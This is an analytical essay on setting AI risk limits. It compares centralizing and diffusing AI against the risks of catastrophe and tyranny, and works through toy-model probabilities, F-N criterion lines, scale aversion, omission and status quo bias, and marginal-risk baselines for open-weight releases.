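### Limits in the worked example

In the worked example, a government does state probabilities. It gives centralizing a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 4% chance of tyranny, and diffusing a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of tyranny.

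| Limit | Centralizing | Diffusing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 2% chance of catastrophe | Allowed | Forbidden |
| At most 2% chance of tyranny | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Both limits | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A government that limits the risk of only one disaster has already chosen its policy, even if it considers the limit a neutral safety standard. The result doesn't depend on how much anyone values AI's benefits. If restricted benefits were worth 90 instead of 97, centralizing would score 87.10 and diffusing 94.40, but a 2% limit on catastrophe would still require centralizing. Koessler and colleagues say that regulators should consider benefits when they set a limit. That helps only if regulators know roughly what the benefits will be, and they may have to revise the limit as they learn more.

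With both limits in force, the government has no permitted option, as under the strict precautionary principle. It could treat the limits as targets for improvement, as in other industries, where a company whose activity exceeds a limit adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. If new checks on a central project halved its chance of tyranny to 2%, centralizing would meet both limits. Diffusing would meet them if better defences cut its chance of catastrophe by three-fifths. The government could then choose the option whose safeguards are easier to build, which seems reasonable if either set can be built in time.

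The two-risk model, in which a government can choose any degree of centralization c, shows when a compromise can keep both risks within their limits. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1(1 − c)² and the risk of tyranny is 0.1c². A 2% limit on catastrophe then requires c to be at least 0.55, and a 2% limit on tyranny requires it to be at most 0.45, so no value of c meets both. If both limits are 2.5%, exactly one policy is allowed, at c = 0.5. If the risks are linear in c instead, both limits have to be at least 5% before any policy is allowed. The strictest pair of limits that a government can consistently adopt therefore depends on how the risks vary with c, and it could easily announce a pair that no policy satisfies.

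Another response is to set a single limit on total risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe the established risk-management principle "globally at least equivalent", under which a greater risk in one place can be acceptable if risks elsewhere are reduced by at least as much. They leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make an AI model unacceptable overall.

Applying this principle to tyranny and catastrophe requires deciding how much of one is equivalent to a given amount of the other. At the original utilities, catastrophe loses 100 units and tyranny loses 60, so the expected loss from disasters is 3.4 units under centralizing and 5.6 under diffusing. Only centralizing meets a limit of 4.5 units. If the two losses are swapped, the expected losses become 4.6 and 4.0, and only diffusing meets the same limit. A combined limit avoids the deadlock, but people who disagree about which disaster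 is worse will disagree about which policy meets it.

### The missing limit on concentration of power

According to Stelling and colleagues, companies typically monitor two to four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Concentration of power isn't on the list, and it differs from loss of control because a tyrant could have perfectly obedient AI. A policy could still mention concentrated power in passing, but none of the 12 companies gave a probability-weighted tolerance for any risk, so none had a numerical limit on the chance of tyranny. The EU Code doesn't set a common limit either, because signatories specify their own criteria.

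The reasons for the omission aren't clear, but OpenAI and Meta list their tests for including a risk, such as whether it is plausible, severe, measurable, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Lasting tyranny is severe and by definition very hard to remedy, and many people find it plausible. Measurability would probably be the hardest test for it to meet.

If companies and governments set risk limits only for catastrophe, their safeguards will tend to narrow access to AI. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the usual responses are to guard the weights, screen users and withhold the most dangerous abilities. No threshold requires a company to widen access when too few people control a powerful system.

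Suppose a government in the two-risk model picks the least centralized policy that meets its limit on catastrophe. With a limit of 2%, it chooses c = 0.55, and the chance of tyranny is 3.1%. If a frightening incident leads it to tighten the limit to 0.5%, it chooses c = 0.78, and the chance of tyranny nearly doubles to 6.0%. The chance of one disaster or the other rises from 5.1% to 6.5%. The government might still want this if it thinks tyranny is much less bad than catastrophe, but if it thinks they are equally bad, the stricter limit has made things worse by its own standards.

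A company could object that limits on its own power don't belong in its safety policy, and that courts, elections and competition law exist to provide them. This is a good reason not to rely on companies' own limits. But it also means that a government that adopts the companies' thresholds as its standard for AI covers only part of the risk, and needs to set limits for the rest itself.

A limit on tyranny would also need different tests. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds poorly suit some risks that model testing doesn't reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. The same is true of concentrated power, because a model poses a different risk of tyranny if one government controls it than if a hundred rival companies can all run it. Inspectors would have to examine who controls a model as well as the model itself. They could measure how far a developer's internal systems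 are ahead of those available to everyone else, or count how many people have to approve a change to a system's instructions.

The first of these measures would require information that companies rarely publish. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and Ziosi and colleagues find that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on this internal use than about public releases.

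### Per model, per year or per developer

A limit of 0.1% can be strict or lax depending on what it applies to. The table compares one project that releases two models a year to five developers that each release four a year. It shows the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years, assuming the risks are independent and each is exactly at the limit.

| The 0.1% limit applies to | One project | Five developers |
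| --- | --- | --- |
| Each model | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| Each developer, per year | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| All developers together, per year | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A per-model limit lets total risk grow as more developers release more models. A shared yearly limit caps the total, but each of the five developers can impose only 0.02% a year, and every new developer reduces the others' share. That would give established companies a safety argument for keeping newcomers out. A government that adopts a shared limit therefore has a reason to prefer fewer developers, whatever it thinks about concentrated power. As in the urn argument against having many AI projects, the number of models matters less if their risks aren't independent.

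Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit companies, but they note that a group might need several years to develop a biological weapon, so its attack would fall outside that period. Published weights create a similar problem because nobody can recall them. If a model with published weights carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year for ten years, it meets a yearly limit of 1%, yet the total risk is about 4.9%. If the developer instead keeps the weights private and withdraws the model after two years, the total risk is about 1%. Both releases meet the yearly limit, but a limit on the risk over a model's whole lifetime would account for the difference between them.

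A regulator also has to decide how finely to divide the harms. American rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in 1,000,000 for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced them with one limit of 100 in 1,000,000 for all three together, which left the total about the same. If an AI company set separate limits of 1% for the chance of a biological, a cyber and a loss-of-control catastrophe, it would accept a total risk of nearly 3%. It could raise the total further by splitting one category in two and giving each part its own 1% limit.

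None of these units works well for tyranny. If each developer has a small chance of seizing power, adding developers might lead to more attempts, but it also adds rivals who could stop any one developer. A regulator can't divide the total chance by the number of developers, because the danger from each depends on how strong the others are. It would have to limit the probability of tyranny for a whole country, or for the world, and then decide who must give up some power when the estimated probability exceeds that limit.

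## Scale aversion: one large disaster against many small ones

A limit on each person's yearly risk of death doesn't depend on whether people die separately or together. If a million people each have a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk, about ten could die separately each year, or one accident every 100,000 years could kill them all. Someone with scale aversion thinks the single accident is worse, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

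People sometimes prefer to spread a risk and sometimes to concentrate it. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, point out that the US President and Vice President don't fly together, so one crash can't kill both. They also quote an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and one of the four available aircraft has a hidden defect. Each person's chance of survival is the same however the family divides itself, but Schelling thought they should all take the same plane, because then it was almost certain that none of them would be left to grieve for the others.

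Rheinberger and Treich call scale aversion "catastrophe aversion" and define it as a preference for less variation in the number of deaths when the expected number stays the same. It is narrower than Buchak's risk attitude, which applies to gambles over any kind of outcome. A person can be scale-averse and still maximize expected utility if the badness of an accident rises faster than the number of people it kills.

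### F-N curves and criterion lines

Engineers show the scale of accidents on an F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people and a 1 in 20,000,000 chance of one that kills 100. At N = 10, F is 1.05 in a million, because it counts both accidents. At N = 100, F is 0.05 in a million, because it counts only the larger one.

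A regulator can then draw a criterion line that the curve should stay below:

F(N) = C/N^a

C is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and a is the slope of the line when both axes are logarithmic. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains that a slope of 1 is neutral because accidents with ten times as many deaths may happen a tenth as often. With a slope of 2, they may happen only a hundredth as often, which makes the line scale-averse.

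The Dutch line for hazardous installations has C = 1 in 1,000 and a slope of 2. It allows a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year at N = 10 and 1 in 10,000,000 at N = 100, so the plant described above passes. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, from the Dutch institute for public safety (NIPV), describes the line as a value for orientation, so it isn't a hard legal limit. Local authorities have to justify a risk above the line and, according to TU Delft, one below it too.

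By the usual British reference point, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This is a single point, so comparing it with the Dutch line at N = 100 requires assuming a slope.

| Criterion | Highest yearly frequency at N = 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Dutch line | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| British point, extended with a slope of 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| British point, extended with a slope of 2 | 1 in 20,000 |

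The British criterion is 500 to 1,000 times looser than the Dutch one. Little of that gap comes from the slope, because the Dutch line is already 500 times stricter at N = 50. But the two criteria have different purposes, and British operators whose risks fall below the intolerable level still have to meet the ALARP test. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates British workplaces, and its guidance on sites with major accident hazards, *COMAH Safety Reports*, quotes the principle that the judgment of what is grossly disproportionate should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Yet according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, meaning risks that matter only because of how many people one accident could kill.

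### Two patterns with the same expected deaths

Compare 100 accidents a year that kill 10 people each with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of one accident that kills a million. Both average 1,000 deaths a year. A scale-averse person could weight each accident by N^1.2 instead of N:

Many small accidents: 100 × 10^1.2 ≈ 1,585

One rare accident: 0.001 × 1,000,000^1.2 ≈ 15,850

The rare accident is now ten times worse. If the exponent were 2, as in the Dutch line, it would be 100,000 times worse.

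Other measures of scale aversion give different answers. According to TU Delft, a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed adding three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths. If the small accidents happen independently, their yearly total has a standard deviation of about 100 deaths, compared with about 31,600 for the rare accident. The small accidents then score about 1,300 and the rare accident about 95,800, so the rare accident is about 74 times worse by this measure.

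The comparison also depends on what counts as one disaster. If the exponent of 1.2 applies to each year's total deaths instead of each accident, the rare accident is only four times worse. If it applies to each century's total, the ratio falls to about 1.6, because 100,000 people will die in small accidents over a century. Rheinberger and Treich's definition doesn't specify whether the deaths have to share a time, a place or a cause. A regime that executes 1,000 people a year, one at a time, for 1,000 years could therefore be counted as a million small disasters or one enormous one. With an exponent of 1.2, counting it as one makes it about 16 times worse.

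### Why criterion lines can be inconsistent

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that criterion lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. Evans and Høj (2023) set out the proof in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. It needs only one counterexample.

1. Take the line F(N) = 1/N. One system has an accident that kills 10 people every 10 years on average, and another has one that kills 100 people every 100 years. Both are exactly on the line, so each is only just tolerable.
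2. A regulator who judges them together should find the combination only just tolerable too. The combined limit is the sum of the two separate limits, or 2/N.
3. At N = 10, the combined frequency is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 a year and the limit is 0.2. At N = 100, they are 0.01 and 0.02. The combination therefore uses at most 55% of its limit.

Two systems that only just met the limit now appear to be well within it, although nothing about them has changed. If the regulator had applied the original line to the combination, 0.11 would have exceeded the limit of 0.1, and both systems would have failed. An AI regulator would face this problem when deciding whether to treat five developers as five systems or one industry.

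Evans and Verlander also object that a criterion line tests a system only at the point where it comes closest to the limit or exceeds it by most. A system whose only accident kills 1,000 people once in 1,000 years touches the line 1/N at one point and causes one death a year on average. A system that follows the line from N = 1 to N = 1,000 causes about 7.5 deaths a year, yet both count as just tolerable.

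They recommend instead adding up the expected harm from all accidents, with each size weighted as the regulator chooses. These sums are consistent because the harm from two systems together always equals the sum of their separate harms. A regulator can still use N^1.2 as the weight, so the proof is an argument against lines but doesn't refute scale aversion.

### Which AI policy has which pattern

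Centralizing AI can make failures happen together. Suppose ten cities use AI to run their water supplies, and each faces a 1% yearly chance of a failure that kills 1,000 people. If the cities use unrelated systems, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one fails, but almost no chance that all ten do. If they share one system that fails everywhere at once, there is a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths. The expected number of deaths is 100 a year in both cases.

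Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) prove in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that, for two people whose individual risks stay the same, a higher correlation between those risks always makes the number of deaths more spread out. Floods are a practical example. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, a study of Dutch flood policy, finds that the possibility of one event flooding several protected areas at once significantly affects the national risk of mass death.

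With an exponent of 1.2, the shared water system is about 1.6 times as bad as the separate ones. It would still be better if central testing cut its chance of failure from 1% to below about 0.63%. A moderate gain in reliability can therefore outweigh this much scale aversion.

Sharing AI widely also does not guarantee that failures will be separate. If all ten cities download the same published model, they may share its flaws even though each controls its own copy. A central operator could at least correct every copy at once, whereas the cities would each have to install the correction.

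People could misuse widely shared AI to cause frequent small disasters, such as the sabotage of a factory, or rare enormous ones, such as a pandemic. This table uses invented frequencies, chosen so that every pattern causes 1,000 expected deaths a year.

| Pattern | Weighted harm (N^1.2) |
| --- | --- |
| Shared central system: 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths | 15,800 |
| Diffusion, small misuse only: 100 accidents with 10 deaths each | 1,600 |
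| Diffusion, small misuse and a pandemic: 50 accidents with 10 deaths each, and a 1 in 200,000 chance of 100 million deaths | 20,700 |

A scale-averse government should prefer diffusion if misuse stays small, and centralization if a pandemic is possible at these odds. In the third row, the pandemic accounts for half of the expected deaths but about 96% of the weighted harm. Two equally scale-averse advisers could therefore disagree about centralization because they disagree on the factual question of whether AI could help someone make a pandemic pathogen.

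### Whether people are scale-averse

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said the public seemed to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rare severe ones. Most experiments since then haven't found this. Rheinberger and Treich's review lists 19 results from studies in which people made choices about other people's lives. Of these, 13 suggest the opposite of scale aversion, three suggest scale aversion, and three are mixed.

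In a 1984 study, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. In a 1995 study of the London Underground, 67% of 222 people thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse.

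In a 2010 experiment, Rheinberger asked people to trade off the frequency of road accidents against the number of deaths in each. He estimated an exponent of 0.84, so an accident with twice as many deaths counted as only about 1.8 times as bad. Participants said they would hold a planner responsible for repeated small accidents but saw a rare large one as bad luck. This exponent completely changes the order in the table above. The shared central system is best at about 110, diffusion with a pandemic scores about 370, and diffusion with only small misuse is worst at about 690.

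That figure would be a poor basis for AI policy, however, because the road accidents in his experiment killed between one and six people, and most of the other studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Answers also depend on the hazard and the wording. For example, a 2006 study of nuclear accidents found scale aversion. When the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described two responses to a disease in terms of deaths, 78% of people chose the gamble over a guaranteed number of deaths. When they described the same responses in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the guaranteed result.

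People may also be bad at imagining large numbers of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich discuss "psychophysical numbing", in which each additional death has less emotional effect than the one before. If numbing explains the results, a government has little reason to follow them, because many participants might reject their own answers on reflection.

The role in which people answer could matter too. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007), a report for HSE, includes a review by Michael Spackman, who argues that people may care about the scale of accidents as citizens but much less as users thinking of their own safety. A passenger cares about her own chance of dying in a train crash, however many others die with her. The choice between centralizing and diffusing AI is a question for citizens, so surveys about personal safety are probably a poor guide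 to it.

### Equal risks and shared fates

Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that scale aversion can conflict with fairness when people's risks are independent. Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, so there will be exactly one death. If a planner instead gives each of them an independent 50% risk, the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does. More generally, the chance that both die is the product of their risks, which, for a fixed sum, is largest when the risks are equal. Sharing risk more equally therefore makes the number of deaths more variable, which a scale-averse person wants to avoid.

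Experiments on this conflict have had opposite results. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), Hammerton and colleagues offered a choice between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1% risk of death for each of the 100. Of 118 people, 100 approved of the certain death, which is the scale-averse answer. In a later replication by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

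Keller and Sarin also asked people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. If everyone got the same dose, each would have a 10% risk of death. If only the northerners got it, they would have a 5% risk and the southerners 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as evidence against scale aversion, but it is weak evidence because the variance in the number of deaths is similar for both options, at 9.0 with equal doses and 8.75 with unequal ones. The choice therefore mostly tested fairness and hardly tested attitudes to scale. Keller and Sarin (1988) conclude in *Equity in Social Risk* that people care about how deaths are distributed as well as how many there are.

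Keeney's conflict between sharing risk equally and avoiding large disasters can disappear when risks aren't independent. If a coin toss decides which of two people will die, each faces a 50% risk and exactly one dies, so the risk is fair in advance and the number of deaths is limited. Bernard and colleagues stress that dependent risks are now the norm. The risks from widely shared AI would also be dependent, so Keeney's theorem alone doesn't show that equal exposure to AI must make its disasters larger.

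Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, goes further and argues that a disaster that everyone shares can be less bad than one that singles out victims. He rates each possible result by finding the equal level of well-being that would be just as good for society, then takes the average over the possible results. Suppose that living is worth 100, dying is worth 0, and society's dislike of inequality makes one death among two people as bad as both having a well-being of 25. Three hazards with one expected death then rank as follows:

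| Hazard | Average social value |
| --- | --- |
| Exactly one of the two dies | 25 |
| Each has an independent 50% risk | 37.5 |
| Both die or neither dies, with equal chances | 50 |

A scale-averse person would rank them in the opposite order. Fleurbaey defends his ranking partly by arguing that when everyone faces the same risk and the same fate, society is like one person taking a gamble and should respect the preference everyone shares. He finds it especially intuitive that a hazard certain to kill someone is worse than one that may kill nobody.

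Under Fleurbaey's rule, the well-being of people whom a risk doesn't affect can change how society should judge that risk. Even the well-being of people who have died can matter, if the living might end up worse off than the dead were. He calls this problem a serious challenge, but suggests that some concern about becoming worse off than earlier generations is reasonable.

He concedes that his order is less intuitive for hazards that kill either everybody or nobody, but he attributes this to an "illusion". He suggests that people want to avoid such a catastrophe whatever the sacrifice because they worry that it threatens the existence of later generations. He excludes that effect by assuming a fixed population that already includes everyone who matters. This assumption may be reasonable for a train crash, but for an AI catastrophe the effect on later generations may be the most important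 consideration.

### Extinction as a separate case

A 1% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 1% of people both mean about 80 million expected deaths. In Jones's model of what safety is worth, the two are equally bad if future generations are given no weight, because each person's risk of death is 1% either way. But in the second case, more than seven billion people survive and can rebuild.

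Scale aversion doesn't capture this difference well. Suppose humanity could have a million more good years, and would lose 1,000 of them recovering from a disaster that killed 99% of people. Killing the last 1% as well would make the loss of future years 1,000 times larger, but would raise N^1.2 by only about 1%. The exponent would have to be nearly 700 to match that increase. Someone who values the long future should therefore treat extinction as a separate outcome with its own utility, however she weighs the scale of other disasters. There is less reason to do this if she doesn't count the absence of future lives as a loss.

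The legal scholar Richard Posner tried to put a dollar value on extinction. As Rheinberger and Treich recount, he valued each life at $28 million, a figure set deliberately high to reflect the horror of extinction, and multiplied it by a population of 12 billion in 2100 to get $336 quadrillion. He included no separate term for the future. This makes extinction exactly twice as bad as losing half the population, so the estimate leaves out the loss of any chance to recover.

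Disasters that fall short of extinction can also do more harm than their immediate death tolls suggest. Rheinberger and Treich quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with 200 certain deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein thinks losing about two-thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200 people. Hospitals, farms and governments might stop working, for instance. An analyst can count the further deaths and poverty from such a collapse as part of the outcome, but if she also applies an exponent of 1.2 to account for the collapse, she counts the same harm twice.

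### Why industrial lines don't extend to billions of deaths

At N = 8 billion, the Dutch line would allow extinction about once in 64 billion trillion years. The British point, extended with a slope of 1, would allow it once in 800 billion years. No test or accident record could show that an AI system meets either limit. The two limits differ by a factor of 80 billion, compared with 1,000 at N = 100, because a small difference in slope has a large effect over such a wide range.

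Dutch regulators developed their line for a much smaller problem than AI catastrophe, filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas, and then applied it to other hazardous sites, as *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* recounts. The line applies to one installation at a time and assumes that the surrounding country can treat the injured and rebuild. Even for ordinary industrial accidents, estimates of risk can vary by orders of magnitude with the model and the engineer's judgment. Dutch regulators therefore prescribed a single model, but no comparable model of AI catastrophe exists.

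In the worked example, even slight scale aversion can change the recommendation. Suppose the proliferation catastrophe kills 1.2 billion people, and its loss of 100 units counts each of those deaths the same as a death that happens alone. Many of the forgone benefits are deaths that happen alone, since patients who miss a cure die one at a time. If the losses from tyranny and restriction stay the same, the recommendation switches from diffusing to centralizing once the catastrophe counts for about 16% more. At 1.2 billion deaths, an exponent of 1.008 on the death toll is enough to cause the switch, and an exponent of 1.2 makes the catastrophe 65 times as bad.

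Rheinberger's exponent of 0.84 would instead shrink the loss from 100 units to about 3.5 and increase diffusion's lead from 0.65 to about 4.5. The deaths of more than a billion people would then be hardly worse than restricted benefits, which lose 3 units. Almost nobody believes that, and no survey can measure an exponent to the third decimal place. It would be better for an adviser to say directly how bad she thinks a billion deaths would be than to extrapolate from road accidents or filling stations.

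## Omission bias and the status quo in judging release and restriction

The worked example compares centralizing and diffusing AI as if both were new. A real government already has some policy and must decide whether to change it. People often judge a policy more harshly when it would be a change than when it is already in place, so two advisers who agree on every number may still disagree because they treat different policies as the status quo.

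Omission bias depends on whether harm results from acting, while status quo bias depends on whether an option is the current state of affairs. Loss aversion is a third tendency, to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, both measured from a reference point.

Omission bias, status quo bias and loss aversion usually favour the same option, because keeping things as they are usually requires no action and doesn't feel like a loss. But they can favour different options. Suppose AI is widely shared today, and a law will centralize it next month unless the government repeals that law. Status quo bias favours repeal, which keeps AI shared, while omission bias favours leaving the law alone. Ritov and Baron (1990) report in *Reluctance to vaccinate* that when they separated these two biases in other experiments, people cared about whether they had to act and not about preserving the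 status quo.

Loss aversion depends on the reference point, which can depend on wording. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) recounts that credit card companies lobbied to have the difference between cash and card prices called a "cash discount" rather than a "credit card surcharge", presumably because customers mind paying a surcharge more than missing a discount. Similarly, a limit on AI can sound like the loss of something people have or like a gain they will forgo.

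### The vaccination experiments

Ritov and Baron asked 53 undergraduates about a disease that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the disease completely, but its side effects would kill some children, not necessarily those the disease would have killed. The students gave the highest number of vaccine deaths per 10,000 children at which they thought the government should make the vaccine compulsory. Any number below 10 would save lives overall, but 23% of the students would accept no vaccine deaths, and 57% set a limit between 1 and 8. Only 9% answered 9 or 10.

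In another version, the vaccine killed only children who would have died of the disease anyway. The number of survivors at each death rate was the same as before, but 47% of the students now accepted a rate of 9. They seem to have objected mainly to causing a death that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Raising the price of the vaccine from $2 to $10 per child made almost no difference, so cost doesn't explain the results.

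In a second experiment, 28 students answered questions about vaccinating a child of their own. On average, they accepted about 5.5 deaths per 10,000 vaccinated children if side effects caused the deaths, and about 7.1 if the disease caused them because the vaccine had failed.

Omission bias can also combine with a dislike of ambiguity. Ritov and Baron told 30 students that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine, but that no test could identify them. This made 18 students less willing to vaccinate and 3 more willing. When the students were told instead about a group especially vulnerable to the disease, 8 became less willing and 10 more willing. Missing information about the action discouraged people from taking it, while missing information about inaction had no consistent effect. People may therefore worry most about unknown misuse if they think of publishing a model as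 the action, but more about the unknown effects of restriction if they think of restricting it as the action.

These were small groups of students answering hypothetical questions, and other studies find weaker effects. In one that Ritov and Baron cite, people chose between a disease with a 20% chance of death and a treatment with a 15% chance. In 13% of cases they refused the treatment because they didn't want to be responsible for deaths. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combines results from 21 samples and finds an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). It also finds some signs that studies without an effect went unpublished. The effect was stronger for moral judgments and blame than for decisions, so omission bias may affect how harshly people judge a government afterwards more than it affects what they would have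 done themselves.

People also seem more willing to act when they decide for others. In an online study described by Scientific American, 2,400 people imagined a flu with a 10% chance of causing death and a vaccine with a 5% chance of doing so. Those who played a parent, a doctor or a medical director were more likely to choose the vaccine than those who chose for themselves. The result gives some reason to hope that officials are less prone to omission bias than patients.

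### Experiments on the status quo

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard a questionnaire about hypothetical decisions. Some students saw a neutral list of options, and others saw the same options with one described as the current arrangement. In one question, a highway commission had to divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. When the list was neutral, 18% of students chose to spend 70% on cars. The figure was 52% when that option was the current arrangement and 16% when a different option was.

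That was one of the larger effects. Across all the questions, the results roughly fit this formula:

Share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 17% + 0.83 × its share on a neutral list

If half of people would choose an option from a neutral list of two, about 59% would choose it when it is the status quo. Students with stronger preferences showed less bias toward it.

In another question, students divided scarce water between a town and nearby farms. On average, they gave the town 153,000 acre-feet if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000 in an earlier drought, and 200,000 if he had given it 300,000. Their answers moved by about a quarter of the difference in starting points. If people chose the degree of centralization c in the same way, moving the starting point from 0 to 1 would raise their preferred c by about 0.25. In the two-risk model with squares, preferred c differs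 by the same amount between someone who thinks tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad and someone who thinks tyranny is three times as bad.

Students' answers to a question about office rents give a rough estimate of loss aversion. Those who imagined working in an older building would pay about 10% of the rent to move to a newer, better-located one. Those who imagined already being in the newer building wanted a rent cut of about 22%, measured on the same base, to move to the older one. Losing the better office therefore counted about 2.2 times as much as gaining it.

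Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions online with two groups of 311 and 316 Americans. They found good support for the bias in the questions about the highway budget, investments and jobs, but little in the one about a new car's colour. They suggest the difference arises because changing the colour is free and its result is certain, whereas people may imagine hidden costs in changing jobs. If so, some of what looks like bias is reasonable caution about those costs.

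Real choices follow a similar pattern. Xiao and colleagues describe a study of car insurance in two American states with different defaults. In Pennsylvania, 75% of drivers kept their full right to sue when they could have given up part of it for cheaper insurance. In New Jersey, where drivers had to pay extra for the full right, only 20% bought it.

### The worked example with losses counted twice

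In the worked example, moving from diffusion to centralization avoids 4.00 units of expected loss from catastrophe but adds 4.65 units, of which 1.80 come from tyranny and 2.85 from restricted benefits.

Now suppose everyone gives added losses double weight, which is close to the ratio in the office question. The table includes people whose starting point sets every probability midway between those of the two policies.

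| Change of policy | Expected loss avoided | Expected loss added, doubled | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From diffusion to centralization | 4.00 | 9.30 | Stay with diffusion |
| From centralization to diffusion | 4.65 | 8.00 | Stay with centralization |
| From halfway to centralization | 2.00 | 4.65 | Stay halfway |
| From halfway to diffusion | 2.33 | 4.00 | Stay halfway |

Everyone here accepts the same probabilities and utilities and is equally loss-averse. They choose differently only because they start from different policies. Even a loss weight of 1.17 would keep people who start from centralization from switching.

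Loss aversion also makes people slow to respond to evidence. With a loss weight of 1, centralizing becomes the better policy once the chance of catastrophe under diffusion passes 5.65%. With a weight of 2, people keep whichever policy they started with as long as that chance is between about 3.3% and 10.3%, so a rise in the forecast from 4% to 10% wouldn't change anyone's choice.

### What counts as the default in AI

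AI has no obvious status quo. Many capable open-weight models are already public, so one could take the present set of models as the default and judge both new releases and new restrictions as changes. But the developers of many leading models keep the weights private, so one could also treat publishing those weights as the change. Or one could take continued development as the default, because companies keep training more capable models unless somebody stops them.

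A person who simply dislikes change could support either pausing AI development or continuing it, depending on what she considers the status quo. A pause would preserve AI's current abilities, while continued development would preserve the current pace of improvement.

What counts as an omission also depends on who is deciding. A company acts when it publishes a model's weights, and a legislature acts when it bans publication. If both have a strong omission bias, the company won't publish and the legislature won't ban publication. But if the company publishes anyway to attract customers, the legislature's bias lets the release go ahead.

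A legislature can take omission bias into account when it designs a regulator. A regulator that is reluctant to act will tend to restrict AI under a licensing system, where models need approval before release, but will tend to spread AI if it can only suspend dangerous models. Legislators who agree on the standard a model should meet may therefore still have good reason to care which system they adopt.

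### Marginal risk and its baselines

People who assess open-weight releases often ask about marginal risk, which is the harm a release would add relative to some baseline. This is sensible because a dangerous model may add little harm if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, but the answer depends on the baseline.

In the earlier pathogen example, the yearly chance of an attack was about 0.20% without AI, and the regulator let a new model add at most 0.10 percentage points. Suppose public models have already raised the chance to 0.30%, and a developer wants to publish another that would raise it to 0.32%.

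| Baseline | Chance in the baseline | Added by the release | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.20% | 0.12 points | Forbidden |
| Models already public | 0.30% | 0.02 points | Allowed |
| A rival is about to publish an equally capable model | 0.32% | None | Allowed |

If the baseline rises after each release, small increases can add up, as they do under a per-model limit. If each new model adds 0.02 percentage points to the risk from the models before it, every release passes easily, but after 20 releases the yearly chance is 0.70%, more than three times what it would be without AI.

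Fixing the baseline at a world without AI prevents this, but the models already public would then have used up the whole allowance of 0.10 points. The regulator would have to forbid every later release that adds any risk, however little.

The right baseline is probably what would happen if the decision-maker refused. For a single release, that baseline includes the models already public. But a regulator who expects 20 such applications is in effect choosing a rule, and should compare approving all 20 with approving none, a difference of 0.40 points. She might still approve all 20 if the benefits are large enough.

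Rivals make the baseline harder to choose. Suppose two developers each have a model whose release would add 0.30 points of risk, but releasing the second model would add nothing further. If each expects the other to publish, each can say its own marginal risk is zero. Both publish, the risk rises by 0.30 points, and neither accepts responsibility. Each is right about its marginal risk if its rival does publish, but a government that can stop both should count the full 0.30 points.

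The risks and benefits of a release should be measured against the same baseline. If a public model already gives criminals nearly everything the new one would, it probably gives scientists nearly everything too. Measuring the risks against existing models but the benefits against a world without AI makes almost any release look good.

A marginal-risk estimate also has to include foreseeable misuse, but Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature. A finding of no added risk may therefore mean only that nobody thought to test for the relevant misuse.

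### The drug regulator's two errors

Drug regulators face a similar choice. They can approve a drug that turns out to be harmful, or delay one that would have saved lives. The families of people killed by a bad drug can often identify the cause, while few people know that an earlier approval would have saved a relative. A regulator who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to delay.

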